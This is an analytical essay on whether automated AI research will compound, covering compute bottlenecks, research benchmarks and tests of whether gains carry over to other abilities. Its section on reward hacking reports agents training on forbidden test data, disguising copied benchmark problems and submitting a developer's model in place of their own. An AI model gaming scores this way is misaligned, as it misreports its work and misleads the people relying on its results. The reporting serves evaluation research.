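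Researchers tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. The more a company shifts towards the cheaper input, the higher the elasticity must be. In their main version, a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58 per cent rise in compute per employee. An elasticity that high would mean that compute is not a serious bottleneck.

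The second version counts experiments instead of compute, and assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make compute an almost absolute bottleneck.

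Neither number is reliable. The data include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff counts include people in sales and operations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This especially weakens the second version, as they acknowledge, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close statistical fit is only weak supporting evidence.

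Forethought replies that with better algorithms, experiments need less compute. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments with models that capable. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also improve the frontier model, so a company that keeps using all its training compute still needs as many chips for an experiment at the new frontier. Forethought's reply holds only if small experiments remain informative.

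There is some evidence that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought adds that AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and move to work that needs few chips, such as prompts and tools. But a laboratory limited to small tests would underrate improvements like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. An elasticity of substitution between labour and compute near 1, which halves r but doesn't cap it, is a reasonable middle assumption until a laboratory gives some teams extra labour and others extra compute and compares the results.

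### Limits on parallel work

In past data, research teams doubled or tripled in size each year. Automation could make them hundreds of times larger within months, and the old relationship between headcount and progress may not hold at that size. Trammell's point about the robot factory also applies to experiments, because more chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make any single one finish sooner.

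AI has advantages in coordinating work. New copies start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, followed by slower gains. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although training could make AI researchers more varied than people.

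Hardly anyone has measured these limits. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then repeating the test with better coordination tools. The nearest evidence is a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This is a reason to doubt that a hundredfold rise in AI labour will have the effect that historical exponents imply, although it was a single run and spending more on one agent is not the same as adding others.

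### Retraining

A company can keep retraining from delaying progress by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. In Forethought's example, training takes two months and efficiency rises 30-fold, so the company could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If the company did this for every generation, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, 7 days and so on, for a total of about 90 days.

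The arithmetic is right, but it requires each generation to find another 30-fold gain in a third of the time. The argument also fails if training runs have a minimum useful length, which Ord thinks very likely. Some improvements, such as better tools and short fine-tuning runs, avoid retraining. But a model that can learn difficult new skills only during training will work with the same skills until its successor is ready, however fast it thinks. Retraining is therefore more likely to delay acceleration and limit how sharp it gets than to prevent it.

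### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert doubts that any single bottleneck will decide the outcome. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, gains that grow with each cycle, and no loss of efficiency. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but he also expects enough friction to prevent all three requirements from being met, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

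Lambert's forecast depends on what he means by linear. If the ECI rises by the same number of points every year, effective compute is growing exponentially. On that scale, he is predicting that the speed-up won't compound, though progress could still be very fast.

Lambert explains his reasons more clearly in an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, which responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI eventually makes research 100 times faster or more. He argues that AI is good at raising a narrow score, but that much research consists of looking through data, building intuitions and betting on expensive runs. While training a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that an agent could not have reached by optimizing for a score.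 He also doubted that companies would give scarce chips to AI researchers.

One reader, who thinks a software-only explosion is likely, replied that *AI 2027* already allows for most of this. In its scenario, AI that is perfect only at writing code makes research about five times faster, though the reader would guess three. The 25-fold speed-up comes later, from AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. *AI 2027* estimates that people would need about five years to get from the first stage to the second without AI help. On this view, Lambert disagrees with *AI 2027* about how long the messy parts will take to automate, not about what happens afterwards.

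Two developments since then support the reply. Lambert expected no obvious acceleration, but Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. He also suggested watching whether companies shift compute from research to customers, and OpenAI has greatly increased the share of its research compute that it gives to AI. Lambert's argument still holds on one point, because neither development shows that the speed-up will keep growing.

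### Why the speed-up could stay large or compound

Ryan Greenblatt mainly argues that full automation would speed up research a great deal even if r is below 1. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as a real one but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less progress than the real one should also expect a laboratory with a huge, very fast AI workforce to make far more.

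The comparison is useful, but adding researchers need not speed up progress as much as losing them slows it. If research needed thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, losing half the researchers would halve progress, while doubling their number without running more experiments would achieve nothing. Someone can therefore consistently accept that fewer researchers would slow progress and deny that more would speed it up.

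Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* develops Greenblatt's point for a world where computing power keeps growing. Suppose that r is 0.6 with experiment compute fixed. An improvement in efficiency then adds enough AI labour to produce another 0.6 of an improvement, which produces another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If the compute that runs AI researchers grows as fast as the human workforce used to, efficiency grows 2.5 times as fast as before, for as long as compute keeps growing. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration on a fixed supply of chips, but a growing supply can still produce a large and lasting speed-up.

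Cotra goes further and treats compounding as the default. If AI now lets researchers do ten days' work in a day, better AI should soon let them do more, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Forecasters were much more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025 how likely growth in effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 8 per cent.

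Cotra points out that AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace, so one test of whether the speed-up will last is how fast the labour uplift is growing. Suppose, as before, that efficiency normally triples each year and is now growing 2.5 times as fast, while experiment compute and human staff stay on their old paths. To hold that pace, the labour uplift has to grow 2.3-fold a year if r is 2, fourfold if r is 1.2, and about 16-fold if r is 0.6. If it grows more slowly than the required rate, the speed-up fades, even though AI is helping more than before.

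Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March 2026 and 12 in October, a growth rate of about 6.6-fold a year. If those numbers were accurate, the speed-up would be growing for any r above about 0.9. They are weak evidence, because they come from two informal polls that may not be comparable, but the same calculation gives a prediction that outsiders can check. If r is 1.2, Anthropic's staff would have to report an uplift of about 47 by October 2027 for the company's pace just to stay the same.

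## What AI research benchmarks can and cannot show

Benchmarks of AI research test what AI can do, unlike staff polls, which record how much people think AI helps them. Each benchmark gives an agent a research problem, a limit on time or computing power, and a scoring rule. The better ones also give the same problem to human experts.

### One task from start to score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do post-training on their own. The agent gets a small base model, which has only been pretrained, and has ten hours on one H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) to improve the model's score on a chosen test. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

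In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to solve HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

1. Claude tried the untrained model on 20 problems, and it solved none.
2. Claude searched the web for programming exercises, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove anything that resembled a HumanEval problem.
3. It started training on about 203,000 examples. Almost six hours later the run hit a time limit, only 38 per cent complete. With under four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter run.
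4. The new model would not load. Claude worked out that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it, and the model then solved 28.7 per cent of 150 problems.
5. With 48 minutes left, Claude trained once more on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3 per cent.

The model fees for the run were $4.62. The developers' post-trained versions of the four base models in the study average 71.5 per cent on HumanEval. Across all seven target tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' versions. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent.

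Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to format their answers. Untrained models average 7.5 per cent, but they reach 18.1 per cent if the prompt includes a few worked examples. The gains also varied widely by task. Opus 4.6 raised scores from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent on function calling, in which a model has to write exact commands for other software, but only from 1.3 to 7.8 per cent on creative writing.

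*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 36 tasks that include developing models and writing fast code for chips. It gives seven models three attempts at each task and reports both the average and the best result. The difference matters for forecasts because a laboratory benefits from the best attempt only if it can identify it.

### Older benchmarks and the time horizon

The first widely used tests were MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions; RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems from METR; and PaperBench, in which agents replicate published research. By 2025, agents had reached medal level in up to 47 per cent of the MLE-bench competitions. On RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents beat people when both had little time and lost when both had a lot. All these results come from models that are now well out of date. AI companies still use such tests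 in their safety reports, usually to check whether a model passes a threshold defined by how long the work would take a person. METR also uses the RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon measurements.

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. It describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

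A time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so a 16-hour horizon means work that would take a new contractor two days. An employee who knows the code might need much less time.

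### TasteVal

Most of these tests measure coding and research judgement together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them. The model under test acts as the researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The researcher has 40 hours of computing time on one H100, spread over at most five days.

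The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they did not use. In it, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The supply ranges from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin to 12 million of Zulu, but all nine languages count equally in the score. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, to show how much any later selection adds.

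Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. They had the same coding agent and budget but no AI help in planning. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

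The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (1.7 to 5.0). The quality of their final results relative to the experts' scores has not accelerated, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends are compatible because progress slows within a run. If each doubling of computing time adds one point to the score, a model that finishes one point ahead of the expert passed the expert's final score halfway through its budget. A small lead in quality then appears as a twofold saving in compute. The saving is more useful for estimating speed, but its 3-month doubling does not mean that research results are getting twice as good every three months.

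Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions from the tested models, and none had a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent of which combined published methods. TasteVal therefore provides no evidence that experts are more inventive than AI within 40 hours of computing time. The experts did handle noisy results better. The strongest ones began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

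TasteVal also offers some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used its compute 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53 per cent more. The interval for the efficiency figure, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no gain. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of experiments before seeing them. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the present rate, they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030.

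### What TasteVal implies for compounding

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the speed-up to sustain itself, but they left research taste for later work. Since December 2025, the TasteVal multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, which means that each point makes experiment compute go about 15 per cent further. Jaffe and Sherburn add this to the gain from better AI researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 15 to 30 per cent a point. The total gain per point is then roughly

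(share of spending on experiments × 15%) + (share on AI researchers × 15–30%)

If a laboratory splits its spending evenly between the two and the second gain is 20 per cent, the total is 17.5 per cent, which passes the threshold. If it spends a third on experiments, a third on AI researchers and a third on people, the total is about 12 per cent, which falls short. The answer also depends on a trend less than a year old. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. At that rate, even the first laboratory, which has no human staff, gets about 12 per cent and falls short.

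Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, built by the group behind *AI 2027*. With that change, better research taste alone made progress accelerate without limit in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, because they assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in small experiments on one chip.

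### Results against money spent

A single score compares an agent with people at only one budget. In July, METR (2026) proposed plotting the results of both against money spent. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget where the two curves cross, above which people give better value.

METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

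It then started six AI models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced only random variation. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster, an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster, a horizon of $2,300.

In a test with a budget of $3,300, Opus 4.8 would have appeared as good as a human expert. With $10,000, people would have achieved a gain of about 4 per cent, more than twice the agent's. The curve of gain against budget also shows how much a laboratory gets from adding AI labour. Even if an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice gives less than twice the gain, because the second run mostly finds the same easy improvements. Forecasts of compounding depend on whether the curve flattens, which a score at one budget can't show. If the agent's curve never fell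 below the human one, there would be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this held throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated.

The dollar figures are uncertain because they depend on how much a 1 per cent improvement is assumed to cost people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is more stable, but it reverses at the lowest assumed cost. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

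NanoGPT also provides weak evidence about the ceiling. The human work needed to cut training time by 1 per cent stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, that would put β, which measures how much harder ideas get to find, near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The first records cost only about $200 per 1 per cent cut, mainly because contributors could use methods others had already developed.

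These small gains seem to conflict with TasteVal, where Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best expert. The likely reason is that TasteVal's tasks are new, so a researcher begins with plenty of easy improvements, while 38 people had already put an estimated 1,650 hours into NanoGPT. An agent like Opus 4.8 may therefore speed up work on a new training method considerably but add little to a mature one. Frontier laboratories do both kinds of work but don't publish the proportions.

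### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude models' research judgement using sessions in which its own researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments at which the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were judged better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

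The selection favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor choice. On another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 per cent, a model would beat researchers overall only if they made poor choices more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both figures come from the same moments.

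It is harder to test how well a model chooses a whole project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had stated strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and an experienced human would score about 77. The test measures agreement with expert opinion, so a model could lose marks for preferring a proposal that the experts had wrongly dismissed.

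### What each test says about speed, generality and the ceiling

| Test | What the AI does | Speed | Generality | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench | Engineering, open-ended problems, replication | Weakly, from old models | No | No |
| PostTrainBench | Improves a small model in ten hours | Yes, for one stage of training | Weakly, from which skills improve | No |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | Develops models and optimises code | Yes, for well-specified work | No | No |
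| TasteVal | Plans and interprets experiments | Yes, including compounding | No | No |
| Expenditure horizon | Speeds up training that people have already optimised | Yes, including returns to more AI labour | No | Weakly |
| Anthropic's comparison | Suggests the next research step | Yes, for work that people still lead | No | No |
| TASTE | Chooses between research proposals | Yes, for choosing projects | No | No |
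| Time horizon | Completes software tasks of different lengths | Yes, for the share of tasks AI can do | Weakly, as most tasks involve software | No |

The last column is nearly empty partly by design. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above what experts reach, so that the test would keep working as models improve, but a test like that can't show where improvement stops.

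### Why a high score need not mean faster progress

With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that its own overall speed-up was still well under twofold.

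Real research also lacks a clear score. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data for checking progress, so models had to build their own measures. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so a fair comparison would be somewhat more favorable to the model. But if Opus 5.5's multiplier also halved, its lead over the experts would almost disappear.

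Benchmarks fix compute, usually at one chip or a few, whereas a company's most important experiments can use thousands of chips for weeks. TasteVal's experiments also run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, which is different from needing half the hardware. A company with many chips can run experiments side by side, but it then has fewer chances to learn from one experiment before planning the next.

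Even a multiplier that carried over perfectly would have a limited effect. Suppose that AI planned every experiment at a company and got 2.3 times as much out of the experiment compute as the company's own experts could. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, algorithms would improve about 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, the company's models would improve only about 1.25 times as fast. This estimate excludes any gain from faster coding, but it also assumes that somebody has chosen the right problems, a skill TasteVal does not test.

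### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from about 20 per cent to saturation in fifteen months.

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but saturation still affects it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve that METR fits. METR (2026) calculated in March that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

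Saturation can mislead a forecaster about both the speed and the ceiling of self-improvement. As scores approach a benchmark's maximum, progress seems to slow and then stop, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Tests with continuous scores and a distant maximum, such as TasteVal and NanoGPT, postpone the problem.

### Scores without the work

Agents sometimes raise a score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In PostTrainBench, an AI judge that checked the agents' code and data flagged 23 cases of forbidden training data across five agents. The highest-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.6, accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. In one case it copied HumanEval problems and their tests into its training data, changing them only by adding a suffix to the function names. After several failed attempts at training, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained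 model instead of one it had trained.

When the judge flags a run for cheating, Rank and colleagues give it the untrained model's score. The published results therefore exclude the cheating that the judge caught, but could still include some that it missed. In one of the most striking results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, against 67 per cent for Google's own version. The same agent often trained on the test data for function calling, apparently because the public dataset labels that data "train".

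METR had to redesign its NanoGPT task after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions, putting the timer and scoring code in files that agents could not edit. The agents then found borderline methods, such as stopping training at the first moment the model touched the target, which the maintainer rejected as brittle. In TasteVal, by contrast, an AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit their careful prompts and task design, so the result does not show how the same models would behave with weaker safeguards.

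Reward hacking matters to forecasters not only because it inflates benchmark scores, but also because a laboratory that relies on agents to report improvements will sometimes build on gains that do not exist, or use staff time and chips to check them. In METR's NanoGPT runs, even improvements made without cheating turned out to be smaller when checked, because agents had kept some changes that only looked faster by chance. METR repeated every promising solution at least 40 times to find out which gains were real. Such repetition is practical when a training run takes under two minutes, but not when it takes months.

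## How to test whether gains carry over to other abilities

Most of the evidence so far concerns AI research or similar work. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, for example, applies to well-specified tasks. Cotra describes the same finding as a doubling of capabilities progress in general, which is right only if progress on messier abilities has sped up as much. If those abilities make up half of what people want from AI and still improve at the old rate, progress is on average only 1.5 times as fast as before. A forecaster can choose between the two readings by estimating pass-through, the share of research gains that carries over to other abilities.

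### The pass-through test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose abilities that no laboratory is using as a research target. If a company is training its models for an ability, that ability will improve whether or not research gains carry over.
2. Sort them by how cheaply someone can check an answer. A program can check a formal proof in seconds. A forecast of next year's inflation is just as easy to score, but only after a year. A legal strategy needs an expert's judgement, and experts disagree.
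3. Fix the date when AI began to speed up research before looking at any results. With a free choice of date, it is easy to find an acceleration in noise.
4. Test models from before and after that date with the same tools and budget, in a unit that means the same thing in every field. One option is human working time, as in METR's time horizon.
5. For each ability, work out how much its growth rate rose after the break, and divide that by the rise for AI research ability.

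As a formula, with all growth rates in logarithms:

pass-through = (growth after − growth before, other ability) ÷ (growth after − growth before, AI research ability)

The subtraction matters because other abilities were already improving, thanks to human researchers and extra compute.

To illustrate the test, suppose research ability used to triple each year and now grows ninefold each year, so its growth rate has doubled on a logarithmic scale.

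| Ability | How people check it | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Program, in seconds | 2.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 0.72 |
| Forecasting events | Outcome, after months | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.31 |
| Legal strategy | Expert judgement | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 0.10 |

For theorems, the calculation is (ln 5.5 − ln 2.5) ÷ (ln 9 − ln 3), or 0.79 ÷ 1.10. Without the subtraction, the result for legal strategy would be 0.32 instead of 0.10, because it would include growth that was happening without automated research.

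If automation then raises research ability another hundredfold above the old trend, it raises theorem proving about 27-fold, forecasting 4-fold and legal strategy 1.6-fold. The low pass-through figures are sensitive to errors in measured growth. If legal strategy actually grew 2.3-fold after the break, its pass-through would be 0.22, more than double the estimate. Pass-through can also fall over time, so a forecaster has to repeat the test with later models.

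The test also needs a record of what new data each gain required. An AI might improve at legal strategy because a company paid lawyers to write thousands of practice problems, and that improvement would be little evidence of whether better research methods carry over by themselves. A developer whose research has not sped up is a useful comparison because it may have bought similar data.

### What the 2026 data allow

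Public data cover only parts of this test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate ability scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. It mostly reuses the general index's estimates of benchmark difficulty and re-estimates models' abilities using only the benchmarks from one field. This simplifies before-and-after comparisons, but answers in all three fields are relatively easy to check, so the scores don't show whether gains carry over to fields where checking is harder.

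Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. The general index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index all sped up, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tasks require working machine-learning code that a program can score, so easy checking was not enough to produce a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that laboratories have not trained for. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, because only about a year of data comes from before reasoning models. The acceleration in the other three measures dates from 2024, too early for automated research to have caused it.

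METR's *Q* (2026), an August note, comes closest to a test with the right date. It looks for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August, and AI found at least 18 of those. Firefox's count rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 in about seven months of 2026. Mathematics probably accelerated too, though that is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics preprints doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions.

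METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of optimisation, which include the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the NanoGPT speedrun. One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, and six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4, about 0.12 below the old record, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports an AI-generated proof from November that no method can do better. The exponent in that proof is formalised in the proof checker Lean.

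The other six are still a puzzle, because optimisation is easier to score and closer to AI research than bug-hunting is. METR offers several possible reasons. People may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, models may be better suited to some fields, the records may be poor, or laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Any of these would make the number of discoveries an unreliable measure of the ability to make them, so nobody can estimate a pass-through from these counts.

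The public record shows little change so far in science as a whole. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed preprints up to June and found that papers do not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems have not become rarer since 2022. The fastest growth was in papers about AI. Papers take months to write, so these findings are better evidence about the models of 2025 than about those of 2026.

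Forecasting would be an especially good test because its questions have clear answers, but nobody can make those answers arrive sooner. Epoch AI added forecasting to the benchmarks it tracks only in June 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so measuring the trend before and after the break will require retesting older models.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed makes the most developed case that pass-through will be low. He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI laboratories, where one engineer typically spends a week on a task designed to fix a single observed failure. He reasons that if training on one skill still improved others, laboratories would not need to buy tasks for each skill separately.

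For most skills, Reed continues, there are no examples to practise on. Code is unusual because the text that programmers leave online is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps, so learning more from each example doesn't help. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed also doubts that AI researchers could generate the missing practice themselves. To know whether a simulated negotiation has taught a model anything, they need a way to recognise a good negotiator. Without one, they can only raise a test score, and under Goodhart's law, which gives the essay its title, a score that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A sealed data centre would seem to approach superintelligence while its systems only got better at tests. Some of the necessary information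 doesn't exist yet, because nobody can know what customers will buy or how rivals will respond until it happens. He concludes that broad ability will arrive one field at a time, as companies put AI to work and learn from the results.

The way laboratories train models supports part of this. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the model's attempts. A program can score millions of attempts without people, but when only an expert can judge, every score costs money. Another model can judge cheaply, but training will reward answers that exploit its mistakes. Automated researchers can write the training code and design new tasks, but they still need a reliable score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect narrow abilities to accelerate first, bringing solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields lag behind.

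Even in programming, automatic tests don't check everything that matters. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A model can therefore improve faster at passing tests than at writing code maintainers would accept.

### Replies to Reed

The recent results in mathematics fit Reed's account, since a proof is text that people or programs can check. They also show that, in a field where answers can be checked, training on solved problems can carry over to problems that experts had failed to solve for more than a century. METR quotes Anthropic's account of how an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. A proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis in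 November 2026, and no model could have practised on a known solution.

A second reply is that AI companies can get data from the wider economy through their customers. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which economic growth from AI generates more data, which then improves the models. Law firms, hospitals and manufacturers already hold detailed records of their work. Reed accepts this and advises these organisations to use their bargaining power. His argument is therefore stronger as a forecast about the first months after research is automated than about the following decade.

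The hardest objection for Reed to answer is that people who enter a new profession also lack practice, yet they learn on the job from a modest number of examples. An AI system that learned as efficiently would not need the data in advance. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems to try it on. But they could set aside whole families of games, programming languages and simulated jobs, and measure how quickly a system masters each one from scratch. Nobody knows whether the method that works best on such problems would also let a system learn quickly in a courtroom or a factory.

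In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agree that transfer from games to open-ended tasks would distinguish their views. Narayanan thinks that AI usually has to learn inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can develop, and says that strong transfer would count heavily against this view. Cotra adds that outsiders struggle to build a test for this because they don't know what a model was trained on.

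### Why gains might be broad

The simplest argument for high pass-through is that a better learning method helps with whatever the model is learning. The transformer, which accounts for much of the past gain in efficiency, helped across many subjects. If automated researchers find more methods like it, the gains should spread widely. If they mostly find better training data, which Anson Ho now suspects is the main source of progress, the gains will stay closer to the subjects that the data cover. A forecast of pass-through therefore depends on which kind of improvement automated researchers are making. In the TasteVal submissions, models mostly recombined known techniques, and in the NanoGPT speedrun they mostly adjusted settings. Neither suggests a new general learning method, although a single discovery of that kind would sharply increase pass-through.

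A small-scale experiment by METR provides some direct evidence of limited transfer. METR trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples to follow instructions about how they write out their reasoning. On kinds of task that differed from the training examples, the models' average compliance rate rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent.

Another argument is that AI research requires general skill. A researcher has to read widely, plan months of work, interpret ambiguous results and persuade colleagues, and a system that could do all of this would probably also be a decent lawyer. The argument is good for complete automation but much weaker for the present, because a company can speed up research with AI that runs well-specified experiments while people choose the projects. The best models plan experiments well on TasteVal but are much worse at choosing between research proposals on TASTE, so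 Anthropic's pace doubled while AI still lacked some of the judgement the argument relies on. If the argument is right, pass-through should rise as AI takes over the last and hardest-to-check parts of research.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

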